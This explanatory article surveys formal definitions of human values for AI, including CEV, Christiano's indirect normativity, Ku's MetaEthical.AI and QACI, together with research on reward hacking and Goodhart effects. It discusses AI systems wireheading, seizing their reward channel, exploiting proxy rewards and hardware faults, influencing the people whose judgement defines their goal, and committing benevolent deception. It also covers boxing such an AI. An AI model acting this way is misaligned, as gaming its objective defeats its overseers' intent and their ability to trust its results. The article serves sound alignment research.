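# Whether an AI could exploit a formal definition of human values, and how hardware faults and tampering could undermine value learning

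## Goals written as mathematics and the machines that compute them

Some AI safety researchers want to write a powerful AI's goal as a mathematical definition of what people value. The AI would then search for the plan that scores highest under that definition. The best-known candidate for such a goal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. CEV is roughly what people would agree that they want if they knew more and had thought longer.

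A scheme of this kind can fail if its mathematical definition gives a high score to something people would hate and a strong optimiser finds it. It can also fail when the definition is sound but the computer evaluating it returns a wrong number, because of a fault or tampering, or the AI acts on mistaken beliefs about its own hardware. Telling a bad definition from a bad computation requires a few concepts, the most basic of which is the utility function.

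### Utility and reward

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. An agent that maximises it seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it works with averages. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest sum. That sum is the action's expected utility:

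EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Suppose a ferry has a 0.9 probability of getting a traveller home, which is worth 10, and a 0.1 probability of leaving him stranded, which is worth −20. Its expected utility is 9 − 2 = 7, so it is a better choice than a bus with a guaranteed utility of 6.

It is debatable how well this picture fits real systems. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley counts utility functions and their equivalents among the central tools of machine learning, but uses impossibility theorems in ethics to argue against giving one to a general AI. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes an explicit utility function "by fiat" to see what follows. Proposals for formal goals need the same assumption, so their conclusions apply to other systems only to the extent that those systems behave like utility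 maximisers.

Reward is a signal an agent receives, whereas utility is a judgement about what happens in the world. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The LessWrong post *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* sets out the equations for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power. In these equations, a function extracts the reward from the agent's observation, so the goal refers to nothing beyond what the agent observes.

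A machine that gets its reward whenever its camera shows a big pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips, as Petersen (2016) explains in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, expects a sufficiently intelligent agent of this type to behave as intended only until it gains decisive control over its reward channel. Wireheading is the usual name for obtaining a high score by acting on the score or its inputs instead of on the world. Petersen thinks that several reward signals, arriving through different senses, might be harder to fool than one, but he concedes that they would help less against a system able to redesign itself, since it could short-circuit them from the inside.

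If a utility function is defined over outcomes, a photograph of paperclips does not count as a pile of paperclips. But the agent then needs an internal description of outcomes to apply the function to. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines utility over a model of the environment that the agent learns from its observations and actions. The drawback is that nobody knows the model when writing the function. Soares gives an example of what can go wrong. Programmers want a machine to produce diamond, which they define as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine arrives at a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It may then find no "atoms" in its model, rate every likely outcome the same, and act on the tiny remaining chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

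### Why people stopped trying to list values

Human values are harder to specify than diamond. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce, precisely and forever, whatever moral principles someone gives it. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. If told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy desires, it may rewire people to desire only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they cannot show that every moral theory fails this way. They also cite psychological evidence that people are bad at writing down such principles. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Very few of these men noticed,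 and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

A list of commandments also leaves things out. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes human motivation as a sum of hundreds of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on. If ten commandments successfully transferred the first ten components, the machine would still act in total disregard of the eleventh and all the rest.

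Leaving a variable out of an objective does more damage than it may seem, and Soares explains why with a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001. Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building an AI that acts to bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. This objective depends on the number of happy-looking things, but not on their size or moral worth. Seventy kilograms of matter could make one adult or seventy thousand smiling one-gram figurines, so an AI maximising the count would make figurines. Soares cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimisation often drives the others to extreme values. Forbidding figurines would not solve the problem, because the machine would switch to the nearest permitted way of raising the count.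 Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general claim that a measure that tracks a target tends to stop tracking it when someone optimises the measure hard. For example, smiles are a decent measure of happiness unless someone sets out to produce smiles.

The essay *But exactly how complex and fragile* questions the claim that a small error in the values must ruin everything. It objects that the argument rests on a few examples in which the written values leave something out entirely, and on the assumption that one AI takes over the world quickly and keeps its values forever. Its author guesses that values a machine learns from data would have much smaller errors than values a person writes down. Most of the field took up this alternative of learning values from data.

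Value learning is a design in which the agent is uncertain what it should value and learns it from evidence about people. Soares compares it to recognising cats in video: nobody can write the rule by hand, but people can build a system that learns it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the idea a formal version. The agent holds a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it on its interaction history h, the record of everything it has observed and done. It scores an action by

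EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

where the outer sum runs over possible future histories and the inner one over candidate utility functions.

The post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. The correct utility function depends on where the owner is. If the drone assigns a 70% probability to the workplace, and a sandwich in the right place is worth 1, then flying to the workplace scores 0.7 and flying home scores 0.3. Finding out where the owner is first scores nearly 1, so a value learner has a reason to look for evidence about what people want.

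Petersen raises an old puzzle against this idea, which he traces to David Hume. To learn a goal, an agent needs some standard for telling better goals from worse, and that standard then looks like its real goal. His solution is for the agent to judge its goals by how well they cohere with each other and with its beliefs. Dewey's design makes the standard explicit as the rule P(U | h), which turns evidence into judgements about value, but somebody still has to write that rule. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives one reason this is hard: people care about much more than their behaviour can show, so the rule has to generalise far beyond its data.

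### Coherent extrapolated volition

One could also define the goal by a process that would work out the right values. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls this indirect normativity. People may be badly wrong about what they want or what is right, so this approach leaves part of the work of choosing values to the superintelligence, which is better at it. CEV is the leading example.

Yudkowsky introduces his concept of volition with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls the procedure for getting from decision to volition the dynamic. It starts from knowledge of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, adds what the AI knows about the boxes, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's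 volition.

Applied to humanity, the procedure extrapolates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky envisions modeling each individual mind in as much detail as the question requires. The AI tries to approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a mind, let it think for a year, or observed its opinions after fifty years of growing up. People can also object to the extrapolation itself, since it should include only the desires they would want it to include.

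Yudkowsky calls extrapolated volitions coherent when many of them strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. The volitions must also be free of muddle, his word for self-contradiction, and of spread, his word for unpredictability, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. In his first version of the rules, preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. People's volitions may not agree enough for humanity to want anything in this sense, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example in which nearly everyone wants not to become paperclips but people disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

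All of this is informal. Yudkowsky calls spread and muddle "ad hoc", revises his rules about influence in the middle of the essay, and writes of the whole proposal, "It doesn't say how to do it." He allows for some error by the programmers, because the first dynamic may rewrite or replace itself. But that first dynamic has to be well defined in an engineering sense, and the essay contains no formula for it. Muehlhauser and Helm favour the approach but leave open which extrapolation algorithm to use, whose values to feed into it, and how far those values would converge.

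Such choices can matter a great deal. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of combining conflicting wishes, in which people bargain from a starting point where each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of people would like to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would bring about heaven, the starting point is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%. They would do better to give up the entire future and get nothing, which is worth 0, so the 1% can demand that they do.

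### The universal prior

Researchers have since attempted precise versions. They need a formal goal, which is a goal stated in mathematics precisely enough to have one definite value, even if nobody can compute it. Such a goal has to define every quantity it mentions, including probabilities, and the standard way to define those is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. It is a probability distribution over all computer programs, each treated as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program n bits long gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves the weight.

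Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 13-bit program prints 01 four times and then only zeros. A 9-bit program that prints only zeros starts with twice the weight of the 10-bit program, but it is eliminated because its output doesn't match the data. The other two programs have weights of 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1. If they were the only candidates left, the pattern would continue with probability 8/9.

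The lengths in the example are invented, and real lengths depend on the programming language. No computer can compute the full sum over programs, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever print its next digit. The sum still has a definite value, which is what a formal goal requires. It also gives some weight to every program, including those that describe worlds nobody had in mind.

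### Specification, implementation and substrate

The specification is the goal as written in mathematics. The implementation is the function that the physical machine computes when it evaluates the goal. The substrate is the hardware and low-level software on which the agent runs. If nobody can compute a goal exactly, the implementation is at best an approximation, so it differs from the specification even without any faults.

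The table gives three plans with invented scores.

| Plan | Worth to people | Score under the specification | Score the machine returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Fill warehouses with smiling figurines | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| A useless plan whose evaluation flips one bit of the stored score | 0 | 0 | 128 |

In the figurines example, the specification is wrong and the machine computes it correctly, so better chips would not help. The useless plan's score is wrong even though the specification is right, because a single flipped bit turns the binary number 00000000 into 10000000, which is 128. A better definition of value would not correct that error. The machine picks the useless plan because it has the highest returned score, but if engineers repaired the memory, it would pick the figurines. These examples raise the questions of whether an AI could exploit the definition,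 as with the figurines, and whether the scheme could fail because the AI alters, or wrongly models, the machine that computes the definition.

A plan that only puts a large number in memory is useless to an agent that maximises utility over outcomes, because its present utility function gives no credit for a false number. This holds for an ideal agent, but a physical agent ranks plans by the scores its hardware returns, so a wrong score can decide the ranking before the agent can judge the plan useless. Hardware can return a wrong score, but it is harder to establish whether a search would ever find a plan that makes it do so.

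A search over real hardware can exploit physical features that its designers left out of their model. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects designs, to develop an oscillating circuit. On an abstract model of the circuit board, he writes, the search would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On the real board, it turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. The experiment falls short of the case in the third row of the table, because the search exploited the circuit under test and did not interfere with the machinery that scored the designs.

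## Attempts to write human values as mathematics

Yudkowsky's essay on CEV contains no formula, so an AI could not maximise CEV as he wrote it. Three later proposals try to supply the missing mathematics. They derive a score from facts about people in very different ways, but all three are meant to define a goal that stays good however capable the AI maximising it is.

Most goals do not stay good at every level of capability. The goal of producing smiles has pleasant results when an AI can only find plans like telling jokes and serving cake, but not when it can also find the plan of building smiling figurines. A goal stays good at every level of capability only if the highest-scoring plan is acceptable in every range of plans that some AI could search.

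Orthogonal, a European non-profit that studies the theory of agents, wants a solution to alignment that "would scale to superintelligence". In May 2023 it published a plan with two parts. Researchers would build a formal goal that leads to good worlds if an AI pursues it, and design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. The plan needs both parts because an AI that pursued a good goal badly, or pursued something else, could still do harm.

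### Christiano: one person with centuries to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) proposed defining an AI's utility as the final output of one person's long deliberation about what is valuable. The definition starts with a mathematical model of that person's brain. It places the model in an imagined setting, also written as mathematics, where the person can think for centuries with access to vast computing power.

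A utility function normally takes an outcome as its input. Christiano's procedure takes no input and returns a single number, but the number can still depend on what the AI does. Suppose the imagined person concludes that a healthy world is worth 80 and a ruined world 0. She could finish by working out which of these worlds the AI brings about and returning its value. The AI then has a reason to bring about the healthy world, although it may also have a reason to influence her deliberation.

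*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares Christiano's definition to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). One line can define that number, but nobody could ever count that high. Mathematicians can still estimate it closely because they know how the density of primes falls as numbers grow. Similarly, an AI would predict the result of the centuries of thought in Christiano's definition without running them. It would use what it knows about people, including what it learns by watching them and asking them questions.

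Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, nobody before him had precisely specified a goal that was "not terrible", meaning one that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. This is a modest claim, because such a goal could still have terrible consequences that are not obvious. He did not consider his definition an adequate solution to the AI control problem, and wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition at least lets people state their objections concretely.

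One such objection is that the definition's precision hides a series of value judgments. Somebody has to decide what the model of the brain includes, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* takes hunger as an example. Hunger might be left out because it makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, but knowing what it is like also helps people care about the suffering of others. Somebody also has to choose the person to model and decide how long the deliberation lasts. If the conclusions depend heavily on these choices, a moral question has been replaced by one about how long to run a simulation, and people have much worse intuitions about that.

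A person who knew that the model of her lacked hunger could try to correct for this. The correction would help only if the model had preserved her judgement in other respects, which is hard to check when nobody can run the deliberation.

Some years later, Christiano proposed a different definition as part of his work on getting AI systems to report what they know. He gave two reasons for the change. An AI that could acquire power might still be unable to reason about something as abstract as the 2012 definition. The imagined deliberators also lived so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

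The newer definition relies on people who live in the real world under the protection of their AI. A person today passes the judgement on to someone in a possible future, who may pass it on again, and the last person in the chain evaluates the future the AI has produced. This makes the people easier to predict, but it gives them a stake in the answer. A wiser person may realise that something in the past was a mistake but not report it, because correcting it would mean choosing a history in which they never exist. Christiano said it was not clear how to handle this.

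### Ku: values in the causal structure of a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, which she introduced in 2019 in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, does not use the centuries of free deliberation. She summarizes it as "AIXI for Friendliness". Like Hutter's AIXI, it assumes unlimited computing power. It also assumes a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Ku tended to imagine an oracle supplying this model, though she thought detailed whole-brain emulations would probably be enough.

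A causal model, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it, consists of variables and rules that determine each variable's value from its causes. It can be used to calculate what would happen if a variable were changed. In a low-level model of a brain, the variables might describe single neurons. None would be labelled "belief" or "wish", so Ku has to identify beliefs and wishes from the pattern of cause and effect among the variables.

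She does this by looking for the decision algorithm that the brain implements. Her outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* requires a translation from states of the brain to states of the algorithm, and the translation has to pass a consistency test. Take any brain state b. One can let the brain run for a step and then translate the result, or one can translate b first and then let the algorithm run for a step. Both routes must arrive at the same place:

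translate(brain step(b)) = algorithm step(translate(b)).

More than one algorithm may pass, so Ku adds further criteria. The algorithm should compress the brain's behaviour well, predicting a great deal from a short description. Its beliefs should obey the laws of probability, and it should pursue its aims rationally. It should also explain as much of the brain as possible.

For example, a woman carries an umbrella whenever the sky is dark. One candidate algorithm contains the belief that dark skies bring rain and the wish to stay dry. Another contains a long list of wishes, each to carry an umbrella under a particular kind of sky. Both predict that she will carry the umbrella, but the first is shorter and also predicts that she will cover her bicycle seat, so it does better on Ku's criteria.

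The algorithm's symbols also need meanings. In Ku's theory, the most basic ones refer to a person's own sensory states, and the others are logical and causal combinations of these. For example, a brain can refer to an outside object as the cause of certain sensations.

What people want at the moment is only a starting point for defining their values. A smoker may want a cigarette but reject that desire by her own standards. Ku calls such standards higher-order because they concern what to value or how to decide. A brain's rational utility function is the utility function its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own standards while avoiding unrelated distortions of value.

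Ku first tried to extract these standards and apply them directly, but came to think brains are too messy for this. In her final version, the AI simulates all possible continuations of a person and combines their utility functions. It weights each continuation by how well it meets the person's standards, how much it remains the same agent, and how likely it is.

Suppose, for simplicity, that we multiply the three factors. A continuation in which the person has thought carefully about their standards might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for a weight of 0.072. Another, in which a blow to the head changed the person's values, might score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, for a weight of 0.01. The second is five times as likely as the first but has about a seventh of the weight.

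The last step combines different people's utility functions. Ku replaces the concepts in each function with the things in the world they refer to, so that the functions concern the same events. A social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one ranking, then picks something like a centre of gravity among them. She calls the result an ethical goal function, which the AI is to pursue.

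Ku hoped she had largely turned the philosophical problem of sharing human values with an AI into an engineering problem. She wrote the construction as a program in setlX, a little-known language built on set theory. Ku told readers that the only uncomputable part she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, and that a finite approximation could replace it. She had automated tests for only about 42% of the procedures, generally the easier ones, because today's computers can hardly test a program meant for an infinitely powerful one. The code is good evidence that few steps are missing, but much weaker evidence that the output would be any good, since nobody can run it on a human brain.

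A reader of the outline found a gap in Ku's social welfare function, which ranked outcomes without giving them numbers. From a ranking, an AI can work out that the best outcome beats the median one and that the median beats the worst, but not whether to prefer the median outcome to a coin toss between the best and the worst. An AI that maximises expected utility constantly faces such choices. Ku agreed and said that the preferences would have to cover lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached.

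The same reader noticed that the compromise depends on how the world is divided into outcomes. If a person ranks four outcomes as A, B, B′ and C, then A and C are three places apart. If everyone agrees that B and B′ are the same outcome and the model merges them, A and C are two places apart, and the centre of gravity may move. Ku replied that the first version takes the division of the world as given.

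Other readers doubted that the values are in the brain. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku's restatement of the proposal from 2021, one reader gave the example of a thermostat. Its switch may be connected to a heater or an air conditioner, and nobody can tell what temperature the thermostat "aims" at by examining the spring inside. People's desires likewise seem to involve their surroundings.

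Ku answered that a brain refers to outside things because of how it reasons, which makes outside causes a better explanation of its behaviour than sensations alone. The reader then asked for whom the explanation is better. A being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict a person's behaviour from the particles, without using the concepts of belief or desire. Ku's compression criterion is a partial answer, since a short description can be better than a long one even when both are available. But the shortest description of a brain may not be the one that people would accept as a description of what they value.

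### Leake and Persson: a different question in the same file

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", does not require reading a brain. It is pronounced "quashy", according to Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*. In the version that Leake and Persson published in 2023, a file on a computer contains a question, and a later file contains the resulting answer. The mathematics defines what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question. "Counterfactual" refers to this change, and "interval" to the time between question and answer.

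Using a computer file addresses the problem with Soares's diamond machine, where a better theory of physics left the word "atom" without a meaning. Orthogonal considers it harder to define diamonds in a way that survives such changes than to solve alignment. A string of stored data that is causally connected to a person is easier to define. However, the resulting goal depends entirely on the person's judgement. If the people in the interval wanted a universe full of diamonds, QACI would produce a goal of maximising diamonds.

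The definition must identify our universe before it can identify one file within it. Leake and Persson treat the universe as a computation. They sketch a version that uses a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every quantum algorithm, including one that reproduces our physics. The definition covers all possible starting states of the universe and gives simpler ones more weight, much as the universal prior does with programs.

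Two very large pieces of data help pick out the right world and the right moment. The builders produce one before the question file and the other after it, but before launching the AI. Both would probably include an explanation of QACI, the AI's own code, much of the internet and a copy of a language model. Leake and Persson rely on these data being distinctive enough to identify where and when the AI is running.

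A query then begins with the location of the question file. Suppose the whole world at one moment is the string 110010100111, and the file is the 0101 in positions four to seven. One program splits the string into the file and everything else, and a second program puts them back together. If the second program receives 1110 in place of 0101, it returns 110111000111, a world in which only the file has changed.

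In the real universe, the programs would have to extract the contents of a laptop's memory from a state of fundamental physics. The definition therefore considers every pair of programs that might do this. A pair gets more weight if it is simple and runs quickly, and if the altered world shares much of its past with the original. Most pairs are useless. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, predicts that such programs will return garbage from the immense majority of other worlds and expresses the hope that the working cases will outweigh the noise.

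The new file contains a request, such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the length of the old file. The definition follows the altered world forward in time, where someone opens the file and works on the request. At the end of the interval, that person stores an answer with a signature, a long string that helps distinguish real answers from forged data. The definition searches the altered world's futures for files with the right signature. This gives a probability distribution over answers, because there are many possible futures and many ways to locate the files.

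The answer must be a mathematical formula that assigns a number to each action in a finite list, and any text that does not parse as mathematics is discarded. The formula can also use the details that located the question, so it could in principle send further questions to the same interval. A person who could not score the actions in one sitting might return a formula that passes the problem and some notes to another run of the interval. Orthogonal therefore lists QACI as a possible way to implement CEV.

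Finally, the definition combines the scores from all the ways of locating the files. Leake and Persson suggest either averaging the scores or using a bargaining rule that makes it harder for some scoring functions to threaten others. Suppose the scores are averaged, and two locations have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The answer at the first location gives action X a score of 0.9 and action Y a score of 0.5, while the answer at the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then X gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and Y gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. The AI should return X, and its operators carry it out.

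The weights in this average do not depend on how hard each answer was to find. If they did, a question whose answer was found with a total weight of 0.001 would count one hundredth as much as one whose answer was found with a total weight of 0.1, even if the first was the real question.

QACI scores actions, whereas a utility function would score worlds. The person or the formula must therefore take each action's consequences into account, instead of leaving the AI to work out which action leads to which world. Leake and Persson considered asking for a utility function but saw no advantage in it. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* discusses a similar substitution but does not settle whether an action's expected score can satisfactorily replace a world's expected utility.

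Leake and Persson believed that they had filled in most of the critical details, but some parts are still only requirements. For example, the function that generates signatures must take too much computation for the AI to run by any trick, but little enough for people to run outside the AI. They suggest possibly using quantum computation and confining the AI to classical computers. They also mark the bargaining rule with a "maybe". Until somebody settles these points, QACI is a template for a formal goal and has no definite value.

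The definition also contains no term for what the AI does to its hardware, so the engineers have to protect the implementation separately. The plan is to box the AI so strongly that only its chosen output can affect the world, which would stop it from exploiting weaknesses in hardware or software.

### How the proposals compare

| | Christiano, 2012 | Ku, 2019 | Leake and Persson, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
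| Starting data | A model of one person's brain | A causal model of the world and its adult human brains | A question file and two large sets of identifying data |
| Main assumptions | The model preserves the person's judgement over centuries; the AI can predict the outcome | Unlimited computation; a correct theory of what it is to value something | The universe is a computation; the definition finds the real files; the person answers well |
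| Final mathematical object | One utility value | A ranking of outcomes, later to cover lotteries | A score for each action in a finite list |
| Author's claim | Not an adequate solution, but "not terrible" | A fully technical goal function in an initial prototype | A formalisation with most critical details in place |

Ku objects mainly that Christiano's design extrapolates the whole person, biases included. She argues that the simulated person might grow wiser, but might also stagnate in moral blind spots, go subtly mad in such strange circumstances, or slowly come to hold different values. QACI makes the circumstances less strange, because the person who answers lives in almost the actual world. But the answer still comes from a whole person with the usual biases, so much of Ku's objection also applies to QACI.

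Ku's own design carries a different risk. If her theory of what it is to value something is wrong, the mistake becomes part of the goal, whereas Christiano's deliberator can change her mind about ethics. A commenter on the 2021 talk preferred Christiano's approach for this reason. Ku would rather check the theory against people's concept of "ought". Ideally, she said, the theory would also correct itself, but the 2019 outline does not include self-correction.

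None of the authors proves that the goal would stay good under a very capable maximiser. They argue in effect that if the process returns good scores, a more capable AI will do more good by pursuing them. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses Goodhart's law to question that condition. Suppose there is a correct utility function U, and Christiano's deliberator settles on a slightly worse one, U′, because every small change to U′ looks worse. An AI that optimises U′ hard may produce a world very unlike the one U recommends, even if U′ is a reasonable approximation of U. The essay allows that the correct values might stand out so clearly that almost anyone who thinks for long enough finds them, but does not consider this certain enough to stake the future on.

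In 2023 Orthogonal called QACI its foremost agenda and expected significant progress on alignment within months to years. No new version of QACI or of Christiano's definition seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and there is no clear sign that Leake and Persson have formally abandoned theirs. As of July 2026, Ku's public list of posts and comments contained no version of MetaEthical.AI after the 2021 talk.

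Recent work on alignment treats CEV, the model for these proposals, as something to learn from or move past. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. It aims at practical, immediate goals in a world where many actors pursue different ends.

*Position* (2026) objects that CEV defines the correct answer by what humanity would want, so nobody can use it without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some benevolent deception. The minimum standards are meant to rule this out, whatever the result of the extrapolation. People can check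 accuracy and competence today, which is an advantage over a definition that nobody can evaluate. But somebody has to write down what counts as deception, which brings back some of the difficulty of listing values by hand.

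## How an agent could exploit the definition of its own goal

An AI can exploit a definition without ill will, just by searching for whatever raises the number the definition produces and finding something its designers did not have in mind. This could happen even on hardware that never fails. A small error may decide which plan scores highest. The AI may influence the imagined people whose conclusions determine the goal, or somebody else may threaten them. An AI could also become powerful before it can work out what its definition implies, and the definition would then hardly guide it.

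### Small errors and strong optimisation

Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "proxy" for the reward that designers write down, because it stands in for the true reward the designers have in mind. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when maximising a proxy is safe. It defines a proxy as hackable if switching from one policy, or rule for what an agent does in each situation, to another can raise the expected proxy score and lower the expected true reward.

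For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the two rooms are truly worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot picks a definite set of rooms. Any increase in this proxy means at least one more counted room is clean, and the robot can give up at most the kitchen in exchange, so the true reward never falls.

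This guarantee can fail when policies involve chance. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its expected proxy score is 0.5 and its expected true reward is 1.5. Another policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, so it gets 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, it can hack any proxy reward unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

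The proof is short for agents that can remember what they have done. Such an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between a policy that is best by both the proxy and the true reward and one that is worst by both. Some other policy might have the same true reward as a coin that picks the best policy with probability 0.6, but the same proxy score as a coin that picks it with probability 0.4. A coin that picks it with probability 0.5 would then have a higher proxy score than this other policy but a lower true reward. To rule this out, the two probabilities must be equal for every policy, which means the proxy and the true reward rank all policies alike.

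So a formal goal that is almost correct is still not safe in this sense. If Christiano's deliberator settles on a utility function whose ranking differs at all from the correct one, some change of policy will score higher under that function but lower under the correct one. Considering only policies that already score well does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best score.

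However, the theorem only establishes that a misranked pair of policies exists. The two may differ by a trivial amount, and the AI may never come across them. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable merely because it gives a low score to abandoning the dishes and solving climate change. They also prove that an agent with a finite set of policies always has some useful unhackable proxy that does not simply copy the true ranking. In QACI, the person in the interval scores a finite list of actions, so a scoring of this kind exists, but nothing ensures that the person would return it.

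*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more forgiving definition of a hackable proxy. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. The proxy is hackable only if maximising it yields less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the reward functions it repairs are not hackable in this sense. A similar guarantee for a formal goal would rule out a universe of smiling figurines, because that outcome is worse than carrying on as before.

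The damage from a misranking depends largely on how the errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a plan's score as its true value plus an error. Errors are light-tailed if the probability of extreme errors falls at least exponentially with their size, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

Suppose an AI picks the highest-scoring of n plans. Each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and the true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the light-tailed case, the errors follow the same bell curve and are independent of the true values, so a plan's true value is, on average, half its score. In the heavy-tailed case, an error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. These errors average 2 instead of 0, but subtracting 2 from every score would not change which plan wins. The table gives approximate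 averages for the winning plan.

| Plans searched | Score, light tails | True value, light tails | Score, heavy tails | True value, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 180 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,800 | 0.003 |

If the errors in the score have light tails, a longer search finds better plans, although the score exaggerates how good they are. If the errors have heavy tails, one error in a million exceeds 1,000, while fewer than one plan in a million has a true value above 5. The plan that scores highest in a long search therefore does so because of its error, and its true value is about that of a plan picked at random.

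Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results, assuming that the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, the winner's expected true value falls back to that of a random choice. If they are light-tailed enough, it rises without limit, provided true value has no upper limit.

Developers of language models often try to limit such errors by penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour. This also fails when the distribution has heavy tails. Suppose a model gives its usual answers 999 times out of 1,000 and an answer that scores 10,000 the other time. The average score rises by about 10, but the model behaves almost exactly as before. Because the distribution is heavy-tailed, such answers were not extremely rare to begin with, so the penalty for giving them slightly more often is small.

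Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers. They used them to score 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model and tens of thousands of random strings of tokens. Most of the resulting score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those reward models, but it provides almost no evidence about a definition that rests on centuries of imagined thought.

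Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good plan either, because the errors may depend on the true values. In a variant that Kwa and colleagues describe, only plans with true values between −1 and 1 have errors, and those errors are large. The highest scores then go almost entirely to these plans, and the top-scoring plan's true value ends up no higher than 1, however long the search.

Capping the score would limit the size of any one error, but it can also misrepresent what people want. A stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to pursue profits or avoid losses beyond the cap. If many terrible plans reach the cap along with the good ones, the AI has no incentive to choose a good one.

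An imperfect definition will almost certainly misrank some policies. Whether an agent that maximises it does something terrible depends on the errors in the very highest scores. With a reward model, researchers can at least look at samples, which is impossible with a formal goal that nobody can evaluate.

### When no definition fits every intuition

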